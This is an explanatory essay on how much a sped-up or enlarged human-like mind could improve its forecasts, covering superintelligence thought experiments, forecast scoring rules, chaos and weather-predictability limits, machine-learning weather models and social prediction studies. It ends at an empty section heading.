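# How much better would a faster or larger human-like mind predict?

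## What does it mean to speed up or enlarge a mind, and how is prediction measured?

Some thought experiments in philosophy and the study of artificial intelligence imagine a human-like mind with one thing changed. The mind runs faster, or it has more working memory (what it can hold and manipulate at one moment), more long-term memory (its lasting store of facts, experiences and learned patterns), more neurons, or denser connections between them. Writers use these experiments to reason about how capable a machine intelligence could become. Prediction is a convenient test of such a mind because it can be scored. Here, predictive power means how much probability a mind gives, before an event, to what then happens, compared with a simple baseline.

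The most familiar version is a faster mind. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain experiences a year in about 31.5 seconds of outside time. It experiences about eleven and a half days in one outside second, and about 2,700 years in one outside day.

The usual way to make the idea exact is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Running the same simulation on a faster computer changes only the mind's speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an emulation at a thousand times human speed that watches someone drop a coffee mug. Each outside second lasts 17 minutes for the emulation, which finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. At a millionfold speed-up, a fall from table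 height would last more than four days. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this speed-up from the feeling that time is passing quickly or slowly. A stimulant may make thoughts race, but it probably has little effect on the speed of the basic neural computations, which is what the thought experiment changes.

### From Good to Bostrom

The figure of a million dates back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). In it, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the "ultraintelligent machine", one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good also expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second and put their advantage over the brain at "say a million", but did not infer that the machine would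 think a million times faster. The brain does so much of its work in parallel that Good thought a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well, whatever its pulse rate. Good qualified this conclusion by noting that some of the brain's activity must be redundancy, because neurons are unreliable, so a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out, given some years of subjective time. He called this kind of fast thinker "weakly superhuman" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that rate is tens of thousands of subjective years. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a higher clock speed.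 Vinge found it hard to describe and doubted that speed alone would produce it, giving the example of a dog's mind run very fast. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak kind. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) also used a speedup of about a million, imagining artificial successors for whom half a minute would seem as long as a year.

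The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, whatever its speed. Bostrom argued that the three differ in what they can do directly, but that any one of them could in time build the others, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things.

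That last argument concerns what minds could eventually build, and has little bearing on how well each would forecast next year's events. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, raised questions closer to forecasting in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). She asked in what ways an intelligence can be better, and suggested drawing, for each task, a curve of performance against each kind of improvement. Her example was finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would beat one person by only a little. She could not say what multiplying quality by ten would mean. Grace also argued that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, because it can take the parts of a task in turn and avoids the overhead of communication. The exception she considered was diversity, since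 a group brings different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could vary its approach over time.

Her list of research projects included measuring the quality of intelligence separately from its speed, cataloguing problems that suit a fast mind better than a crowd, and describing how quality improves performance on economically valuable tasks. The discussion below her post shows how hard it is to establish such relationships. One participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the decline, but the counts were the participant's own and do not appear in the thread.

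### Where the million comes from, and why a clock rate is not a thinking speed

All the large ratios come from comparing parts of brains with parts of computers. In the passage that appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compared neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second with processors that run at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took the fastest neurons at 1,000 firings a second and the fastest nerve fibres at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. They concluded that it should be physically possible to make a brain run a million times faster without shrinking it or changing its software. A million is therefore a cautious estimate based on the hardware figures.

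| What the comparison sets side by side | Ratio | Length of a subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at 200 firings a second, processor at 2 billion cycles (AI Impacts) | 10 million | 3 seconds |
| Nerve signal at 150 m/s, light (Bostrom and Yudkowsky) | 2 million | 16 seconds |
| Pulse rates of brain and computer (Good) | 1 million | 31.5 seconds |

The time a thought takes depends on how many of its steps must wait for earlier ones and how long each step takes, so none of these ratios measures the speed of thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates this time for language models on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. Such a chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond. Reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With the other overheads, Nvidia's A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds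 to finish any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds to finish one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A big language model might have to do 200 of these large multiplications one after another, because each needs the previous result. That takes 20 milliseconds for each token (a word or piece of a word), or 50 tokens a second in sequence. In 20 milliseconds the clock ticks 20 million times, and a neuron at Bostrom's peak rate fires four times. The essay estimates that the model is about 20 times as fast as a fast human typist.

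An engineer who works on AI chips replied that this is a limit of shared, general-purpose hardware. The engineer estimated that if each of a model's 175 billion weights had its own multiplying circuit, the model could run one to two million times faster than the brain, but would need about 310,000 times as many such circuits as one high-end chip contains. The essay's author objected that a single chip on the scale of the brain would be more than a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer would instead use thousands of small chips with optical links. That design keeps every chip busy, but a signal still has to cross the whole machine before the next token can begin, and the two did not settle how much delay would remain.

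*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more abstract version of the argument. If a transistor switches a billion times a second, a fast neuron fires a hundred times a second, and reproducing the effect of one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in series, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation counts only serial steps because it assumes that a builder can supply as much parallel circuitry as needed. It also leaves out deciding whether a neuron should fire, which, according to the supplement, would probably take not much more than a thousand serial steps. This estimate and the one in the essay on clock speeds can both be right, because the essay describes machines that someone would pay to run, while the supplement describes what physics would allow. Together they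 give a range of speedups from about 20 times to 10,000 times or more.

Serial speed is also only one requirement. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in a report on the brain's computing power, notes that to match human performance a machine would also need suitable software, enough memory and enough memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory). The millionfold speed-up is therefore best treated as an assumption made for the sake of argument. At a speed-up of 10,000, a subjective year would take 53 minutes, and an outside day would hold 27 years of thought, compared with 2,700 years at a speed-up of a million.

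### Five changes to a mind

Speeding up a mind increases the number of mental steps it performs per outside second. By Bostrom's estimate, a human brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps in something under a second. A copy running a million times faster would perform a hundred million in the same time, but still only a hundred per subjective second. Speed doesn't change the mind's wiring, its stock of knowledge, the number of things it can consider at once, or the pace at which the outside world produces news. An emulation that runs twice as fast likewise needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, which reports the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning. Vinge observed that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, an age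 that a mind sped up a millionfold would reach in a day or two.

A larger working memory increases the number of items a mind can relate to one another at once, without changing its speed. Bostrom gives the human limit as four or five chunks, a chunk being any unit that a person has learned to treat as one thing. He suggests that a mind with more room might grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work out by slow, laborious calculation. On problems where such calculation eventually succeeds, greater speed or pen and paper can substitute for working memory. Bostrom also warns against equating human working memory with a computer's RAM, so a tenfold increase means ten times as many chunks, which has no obvious equivalent in gigabytes.

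A larger long-term memory doesn't improve a mind's forecasts until the mind stores something in the added space, and people store information slowly. Minsky cites a review by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who found that people in memory experiments retained no more than about two bits per second over any extended period. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over a century would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Enlarging and filling this memory changes what past evidence the mind can bring to a question, but not how much of that evidence it can weigh at once. Good thought human memory was remarkable more for its recall than for the amount it retains.

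More neurons can do more processing in parallel within each step, but it is hard to add them without slowing the brain down, because signals have farther to travel. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an elephant's brain is about five million times the size of a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. If nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second and a round trip between any two points must take less than 10 milliseconds, no two points can be more than 60 centimetres apart. A thought experiment that adds neurons and holds speed fixed must also assume faster signals or tighter packing.

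Connection density is the number of links per neuron, or per unit of brain volume. Minsky's figure of a hundred trillion synapses, divided by Bostrom's somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, gives a little over a thousand links per neuron. Doubling that number would give each neuron twice as many inputs to combine without adding neurons. In a skull of fixed size, the extra wiring would take up room and so change much else about the brain. An emulation has no such limit on space, and Bostrom notes that researchers could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex and see what happened.

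Speeding up a mind gives a speed superintelligence by definition. It is an open question whether any of the four enlargements would give a quality superintelligence. For forecasting, the size of the improvement matters more than the label, and measuring it requires a scale.

### Scoring a forecast

Two scores are in common use for probability forecasts. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and lower is better:

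log score = −log₂ p

Good's essay uses the same expression for the amount of subjective information in a proposition, where p is the probability that a person gives the proposition before learning that it is true. A forecaster who gave 50% to what happened scores 1 bit, one who gave 25% scores 2, and one who was certain and right scores 0. In this sense, the log score measures how much the forecaster learned from the event.

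The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared error of the forecast, summed over the possible outcomes. For an event that either happens or does not, it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.5. (Many published studies count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all the numbers.)

A forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing in parliament. If the bill passes, the log score is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, and the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)², or 0.08. If it fails, the scores are 2.32 bits and 1.28. If bills of this kind pass 80% of the time, we can compare this forecaster with one who always guesses 50% and another who says 95%.

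| Forecast | If the bill passes (log, Brier) | If it fails (log, Brier) | Average when 80% pass (log, Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.32, 0.08 | 2.32, 1.28 | 0.72, 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.07, 0.005 | 4.32, 1.81 | 0.92, 0.37 |

On both scores, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true frequency. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Giving 99% to the wrong outcome brings a penalty of 6.6 bits on the logarithmic score, and giving it 100% brings an infinite one, while the Brier score never goes above 2. An overconfident mind can therefore have a tolerable Brier score and a terrible logarithmic score.

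The prediction horizon measures something neither score does, which is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline. For example, a temperature forecast made one day ahead easily beats the long-run average for that date, but one made three years ahead does not. The horizon depends on the kind of event and the baseline. Large improvements in the forecaster can lengthen it only slightly because, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes, many kinds of prediction require exponentially more measurements as the window lengthens.

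### What fixes a predictor's accuracy

How well a mind scores depends on the evidence it has, the assumptions it starts from, the computation it can do before the deadline, and the irreducible uncertainty of the event, which is the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor with the same evidence. Good's account of rational inference includes the first three. In it, a rational person combines initial probabilities with the weight of the evidence, and should also allow for the time and effort that theorizing takes.

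For example, half the coins in a bag are fair, and the other half are biased and land heads 80% of the time. A coin drawn at random lands heads on three tosses in a row. That result is 1.6³, or about 4.1, times as likely with a biased coin as with a fair one, so the probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 80.4%. The best forecast for heads on the next toss is then 0.804 × 0.8 + 0.196 × 0.5, or 74.1%. Over many such cases, this forecast has an average log loss of 0.825 bits, the lowest anyone can achieve after seeing only those three tosses.

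A person who cannot do the sum and falls back on 50% averages a loss of 1 bit. Of that loss, 0.175 bits come from missing computation, and more thinking time would eliminate them. Once the mind has the answer, even running a million times faster would not improve its prediction.

A different person does the sum correctly but starts from the belief that only one coin in a hundred is biased. This person's forecast after three heads is 51.2%, with an average score of 0.98 bits, nearly as bad as doing no arithmetic. Repeating the calculation would not help, because it was already correct, but more tosses would. If the coin lands heads 40 times in 50, this person's forecast reaches almost 80%, and the poor starting belief no longer matters. Real questions seldom involve so many repetitions. Good considered the probabilities of events that have never occurred to be one of the subject's main difficulties,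 and forecasts of such events depend heavily on the starting assumptions. For these events, a mind with more computing power may gain an advantage that the coin example rules out, by thinking of possibilities that a slower mind never lists.

Evidence also changes how well the best possible forecast can do. Before any toss, that forecast has an average loss of 0.93 bits. After three heads the average is 0.825, and after 40 heads in 50 tosses it is 0.72, which is the uncertainty that remains once everyone knows the coin is biased. To get below that, a mind would have to measure something new, such as the coin's speed and spin as it leaves the thumb.

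## How far can any mind predict?

A mind that could measure a coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb could predict most tosses correctly, because the laws of motion determine nearly everything that follows. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within one half-life, and no earlier fact about the atom makes decay more or less likely. The best possible forecast is therefore 50%, which scores 1 bit, and no change to a mind's speed, memory or size would improve that score.

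Two other obstacles remain even where nothing is random. One is chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting data grow exponentially. The other is computational irreducibility, a term coined by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. His *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* calls a process irreducible when the only general way to find out what it will do is to run its rules step by step. Eclipses are reducible, since astronomers have formulas that work for any date without calculating the steps in between.

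Speed helps a lot with irreducibility. If a process takes a billion steps, a person who works out one step a second needs almost 32 years, while a copy running a million times faster needs about 17 minutes. The faster mind must still know the rules and the exact starting state, store the intermediate results, and work through the steps faster than the world does. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where a shortcut exists, and suggests that a bigger brain might use more of them.

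Speed does much less about chaos, because what the forecaster lacks is precise data. If errors double every D days, then

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/D)

and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate:

horizon = D × log₂(tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose errors double every two days and the starting error is 1/32 of the tolerable limit. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast horizon is 10 days. Starting data a million times more precise would allow about 20 more doublings (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), extending the horizon to about 50 days. Another 40 days would require another millionfold improvement. Forecasting a whole year ahead would require data more than 10⁵³ times as precise as the original data.

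Each two days added to the forecast requires one more binary digit per measurement. The extra digits are easy to store but hard to collect. A brain with more speed, neurons or working memory would get no extra digits from the same thermometers, although a more capable mind might combine the existing readings into a better estimate of the starting state.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed horizon

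The formula sets no limit on the horizon, since better data always extend it. The best-known model of chaos, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, behaves this way. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that some fluids are much less predictable. In such a fluid, two slightly different states become, within a finite time, as different as two states picked at random, and shrinking the initial difference does not lengthen that time.

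In weather, small features change faster than large ones. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with figures from a 1972 talk by Lorenz. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the smaller eddies sooner still. All these scales interact, so an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and then to the whole system. Finer measurements confine the remaining error to smaller scales, where it grows faster, so each refinement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

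Palmer's worked example starts with perfect observations and a weather model that is accurate for seven days. The model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform, which is its only source of error. If halving the boxes exposes a new scale on which errors double in half the time, the first halving adds 3.5 days, the second adds 1.75, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

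Halving the width of the boxes in both horizontal directions quadruples their number and requires time steps half as long, so each halving takes about eight times as much computing.

| Halvings of the grid boxes | Horizon in Palmer's example | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 1 |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 8 times |
| 2 | 12.25 days | 64 times |
| 3 | 13.1 days | 512 times |
| 6 | 13.9 days | 262,144 times |
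| No limit | 14 days | No limit |

A computer a million times faster could perform six halvings, which would bring the forecast within three hours of the 14-day ceiling. A further millionfold speed-up would add less than three hours.

Lorenz's calculation used a simplified two-dimensional flow with roughly the size and energy of the Earth's atmosphere. It put the limit of prediction at about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The result depends on how the flow's energy is spread across scales. If energy falls off too steeply towards the small scales, errors there have too little influence and the limit disappears. The dividing line is energy that falls with the third power of the number of waves that fit around the globe. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun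 and colleagues cite growing evidence that errors at intermediate scales grow as they would if energy fell with the 5/3 power, which is slowly enough to imply a limit.

When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid flow have this property. The equations are deterministic, so a forecast with exactly zero starting error could still extend to any length. In real fluids, the random jostling of molecules may limit forecasts even without a starting error. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) describes a simplified model of turbulence in which the effects of this jostling reach the largest whirls after a few turnover times (a turnover time is roughly how long a whirl takes to go round once). If the atmosphere behaves similarly, chaos amplifies microscopic randomness until it changes the weather, and perfect instruments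 would not remove the limit on forecasts.

*Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today replying to Palmer, rejects the popular image of a butterfly in Brazil setting off a tornado in Texas. It argues that molecular friction damps out a disturbance as small as a flap. That may well be right about a single flap, but warm air constantly supplies molecular noise.

### Estimates of the weather horizon

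Zhang and colleagues (2019) put the practical horizon for forecasting weather in the middle latitudes at about ten days, compared with seven days thirty years earlier. A forecast is usually considered useful while the correlation between its departures from the seasonal average and the real ones is above 0.6. To estimate how much further the horizon could be extended, they ran the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from six starting dates, with ten slightly different versions of the starting data each time. They then repeated the runs with the differences cut to a tenth, as if the starting data were ten times more accurate. This extended the horizon by up to five days, but by much less for small phenomena such as thunderstorms.

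One of their cases shows how forecasts can fail near the limit of prediction. A forecast made 15 days ahead missed a cold surge that hit northern Europe in early January 2016. A second run, whose starting data differed from the first by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States. Both runs used the same model, so the difference came from the starting data alone. But the experiment measures how quickly forecasts diverge inside a model, and its results apply to the atmosphere only as far as the model is realistic.

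The five days are close to what the simple formula predicts. A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings, which would give five days if each doubling takes one and a half days, or 6.6 days if each takes two. Lorenz's ceiling matters more as the data improve. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that fast growth from the smallest scales becomes the main source of error only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better measurement extends the forecast by about as much as the formula predicts.

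All these figures are for the weather on a particular day. Averages over larger areas and longer periods can be predicted much further ahead. ECMWF reports that its forecasts of the monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, are skilful months ahead. Its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a large-scale pressure pattern, were skilful to about day 13 in 2013, up from day 9 ten years earlier.

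### Machine-learning models and the two-week limit

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on many measures, with far less computing. They have also reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's network GraphCast to look for starting data that would have produced much better forecasts. They ran the network from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state, compared the result with the weather that followed, and traced the error back through the network to find which changes to the starting data would reduce it. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for progressively longer periods.

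They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. Every forecast improved, and the average error at ten days fell by 86%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over periods of up to 32 days, remained useful by the 0.6 test for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so no one could have ruled them out from existing observations.

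But these were hindcasts. The procedure used the weather it was supposed to predict, which no forecaster has. The results outside the fitted period are more informative. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting data to fit only the first 14 days, the errors after day 14 grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage was gone by about day 30. They also gave the adjusted data to a second network, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. Vonich and Hakim also attribute some of it to the adjustments correcting for GraphCast's own faults.

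They still think that the atmosphere may be predictable at large scales for more than 30 days, and that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. GraphCast is a questionable test of this, because there is good evidence that such networks leave out the fast error growth on which Lorenz's argument rests.

In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six machine-learning weather models against ICON, a physics-based model run at grid spacings as fine as 2.5 kilometres. Every experiment started on 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America, and used five sets of starting data that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON these differences grew quickly where there were storms and then spread to larger scales. In some of the machine-learning models they didn't grow quickly, and those models behaved as if better data could extend the forecast indefinitely. In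 others they did, but Selz and Craig traced the growth to numerical noise. In some models the result depended on whether the program ran on a graphics chip or an ordinary processor.

Those experiments mostly used models that give a single forecast, to which Selz and Craig added small differences by hand. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 five-day forecasts from the same June date with each of four models built to produce a range of forecasts. In all four, the disagreement between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as theory predicts. They concluded that the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. But at a scale of about 400 kilometres, only NeuralGCM-ENS began with little enough disagreement to test this, and its disagreement did not grow as expected. The other three began with about as much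 disagreement as the physics-based model, and at that level it had no room left to grow.

Models that fail to reproduce this rapid error growth can still forecast well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both facts to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of identical design on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and varied how much of the system's data each network received. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than a network trained on only those variables at longer intervals. They infer that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small processes without inheriting their errors.

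Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version had error growth closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one in the artificial system, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run can add an error. The developers meant the one-hour version only to fill the gaps between longer steps.

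Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing butterfly effect is a fault in a model meant for practical forecasting. Their results suggest that simulating everything in the finest available detail can be the wrong way for a mind to use more computing power. They don't establish how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim have shown that good month-long forecasts exist among GraphCast's possible outputs, but nobody has yet found a way to identify one before the month is over.

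### Lives and history

People who forecast human lives have no equations like the ones weather forecasters use. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how far rich data could make up for that. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The data covered 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from the child's birth to age nine. Teams of researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld.

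The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. For grades and material hardship, the best of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions removed about 20% of the squared error that comes from guessing the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the best removed about 5%. Many teams used elaborate machine-learning methods, but the best entries only slightly outperformed a simple regression on four variables picked by an expert. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, and the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the technique.

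More calculation with the same files would therefore probably not have helped much. That doesn't prove that the families' futures were unpredictable, since every team learned from the same few thousand cases. In a 2024 follow-up study, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed members of 40 of the families and separated two kinds of error. Learning error arises when a method has too few examples, or the wrong form, to find the best rule, and more families or better background knowledge could reduce it. The rest is irreducible error, which arises when the survey missed something that mattered, recorded it imprecisely, or could not have recorded it because it had not happened yet. The researchers concluded that poor predictions are to be expected in many tasks of this kind, even with complex methods and large datasets. A mind that knew more about families could reduce the learning error, but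 the rest would require different questions or later interviews.

Microscopic differences can have very large effects on history, as they do in Lorenz's fluid. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They thought it would surely have been very different, and that nobody could know how. If each conception had an even chance of producing a girl, the chance that all three would be boys was one in eight. A forecaster in 1870 could not have obtained any evidence about what sex they would be.

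The example is less convincing to someone who thinks that economic and military pressures would have produced similar wars and dictatorships under other leaders. It also concerns particular people and events, which are much harder to forecast than totals and averages over a population. The number of births next year is easier to forecast than who will be in power, just as El Niño is easier to forecast than a storm.

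### Does a limit on prediction limit intelligence?

In 2016, Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, used limits like these to argue against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting what each option would lead to, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with every step ahead. If each step has ten possible outcomes, a mind that runs a million times faster can examine every possibility only six steps further ahead. A mind therefore has to rely on simplified models, and their errors accumulate. Beyond some point the forecast is too vague to guide a decision, and more computing power stops helping. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarizes the conclusion as diminishing returns, with more intelligence eventually bringing only limited benefit.

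The same article replies that we can't infer from the existence of a limit whether humans are anywhere near it, or how long a machine would take to overtake us. Lawrence would not have disputed the first point, since he tended to agree with Bostrom that intelligence would level off a long way above the human level. But he expected the resulting intelligence to be easier to imagine than Bostrom suggested, because machines already far outdo people at tasks such as weather forecasting.

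Weather is one of the few subjects in which we can estimate how close forecasters are to the limit of prediction. They can usefully predict day-to-day weather about ten days ahead, and the limit is about fifteen, so they have come two-thirds of the way. This took satellites, supercomputers and decades of research, and a person with only the sky to look at would do far worse. A human-like mind on its own may therefore be much further from the limit than human institutions are. For the families in the Challenge, nobody knows what the best possible score would have been.

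An estimated limit on prediction can also apply to only one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall a calculation that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That figure is for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and sees what came next. Neural networks learned to forecast the weather from forty years of records by extracting general patterns instead.

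Lawrence's argument is strongest for plans that a mind cannot revise. A mind that can observe the results and correct its plan needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction. A ship's pilot cannot predict the waves an hour ahead, but can still bring the ship into harbour by adjusting the course every few seconds.

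## What does more thinking add when the evidence stays the same?

The pilot who steers by small corrections gets new information every few seconds, but a forecaster with a deadline may get none. Suppose a forecast is due in one minute and no more documents will arrive before then. A mind running a million times faster would have almost two subjective years to study the same documents. Here speed amounts to extra computation, and its value depends on how quickly the answer improves with more computation, which differs enormously between problems.

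### What a million times more computation buys

A mind that runs a million times faster can check every entry in a list a million times longer in the same time. Most forecasting methods gain much less from extra speed.

Many forecasts come from running a model repeatedly with random inputs and counting how often an event occurs. For an event with probability p and n runs, the typical error of the count is

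sampling error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 50% and 100 runs, the error is 5 percentage points. A million times as many runs make it 1,000 times smaller, or 0.005 points. This barely improves the score, because missing the true probability by e adds only 2e² to the average Brier score. A 5-point error adds 0.005 to the unavoidable 0.5 for such an event. If the model is wrong and gives 70% to an event whose true probability is 50%, that adds 0.08. Extra runs don't reduce this error, because they only bring the forecast closer to 70%.

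Refining a physical simulation takes more computing. In Palmer's weather example, halving the grid boxes horizontally took eight times as much, and halving their height too would take 16 times as much. Halving all three dimensions five times makes the grid 32 times finer, shrinking boxes 10 kilometres wide to about 300 metres, and takes about a million (16⁵) times as much computing. For a smooth process, the error of common methods falls with the square of the box width, so the answer could become about 1,000 times more accurate. The gain is much smaller in turbulent air, and if the equations leave out an important process, a finer grid solves them more exactly without correcting the omission.

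Looking ahead in a game takes even more computation. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, so each extra move of depth, by either side, multiplies the number of lines by about 35. Since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, a program running a million times faster can look about four moves further ahead. Good programs skip any line they can show is no better than one they have already found. At best, this cuts the effective number of options per move to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6, and the same speed-up then adds about eight moves. A program that evaluates positions poorly will still do so for the positions it reaches eight moves deeper.

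| Problem | How the cost rises | Result of a million times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a list | In proportion to its length | A list 1,000,000 times longer |
| Random sampling | 4 times for half the error | An error 1,000 times smaller |
| Three-dimensional simulation | 16 times for half the box width | A grid about 32 times finer |
| Guessing a secret key | 2 times for each extra binary digit | About 20 more digits |
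| Game search, 35 options | 35 times for each extra move | About 4 more moves |
| Game search, effectively 6 options | 6 times for each extra move | About 8 more moves |

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, presents this pattern as a case against Good's intelligence explosion. The argument is that most interesting tasks in computer science need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in performance, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky also gives an opposing argument from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about giving one brain more time, because it concerns changes in brain design.

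A better objection is that the rates in the table hold only while the method stays the same. Skipping useless lines of play doubles the depth of a game search on the same hardware, and someone had to think of that method. A mind with two subjective years before a deadline could spend the first year looking for a better method.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that thinking can improve prediction only up to a limit. He models a predictor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the bag-of-coins example. Better calculation stops helping once the calculations are perfect, hardware limits speed, and getting better data requires contact with the world. He also argues that no mind can intelligently improve its prior probabilities, because they are by definition what it believed before it saw the data.

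The argument shows that there are limits, but not that human forecasters are near them. Its treatment of prior beliefs also assumes that the predictor has listed every hypothesis in advance, which people don't do. A detective who has never considered that the victim staged the burglary gives that theory no probability, but could think of it without finding another clue.

### Information that takes work to extract

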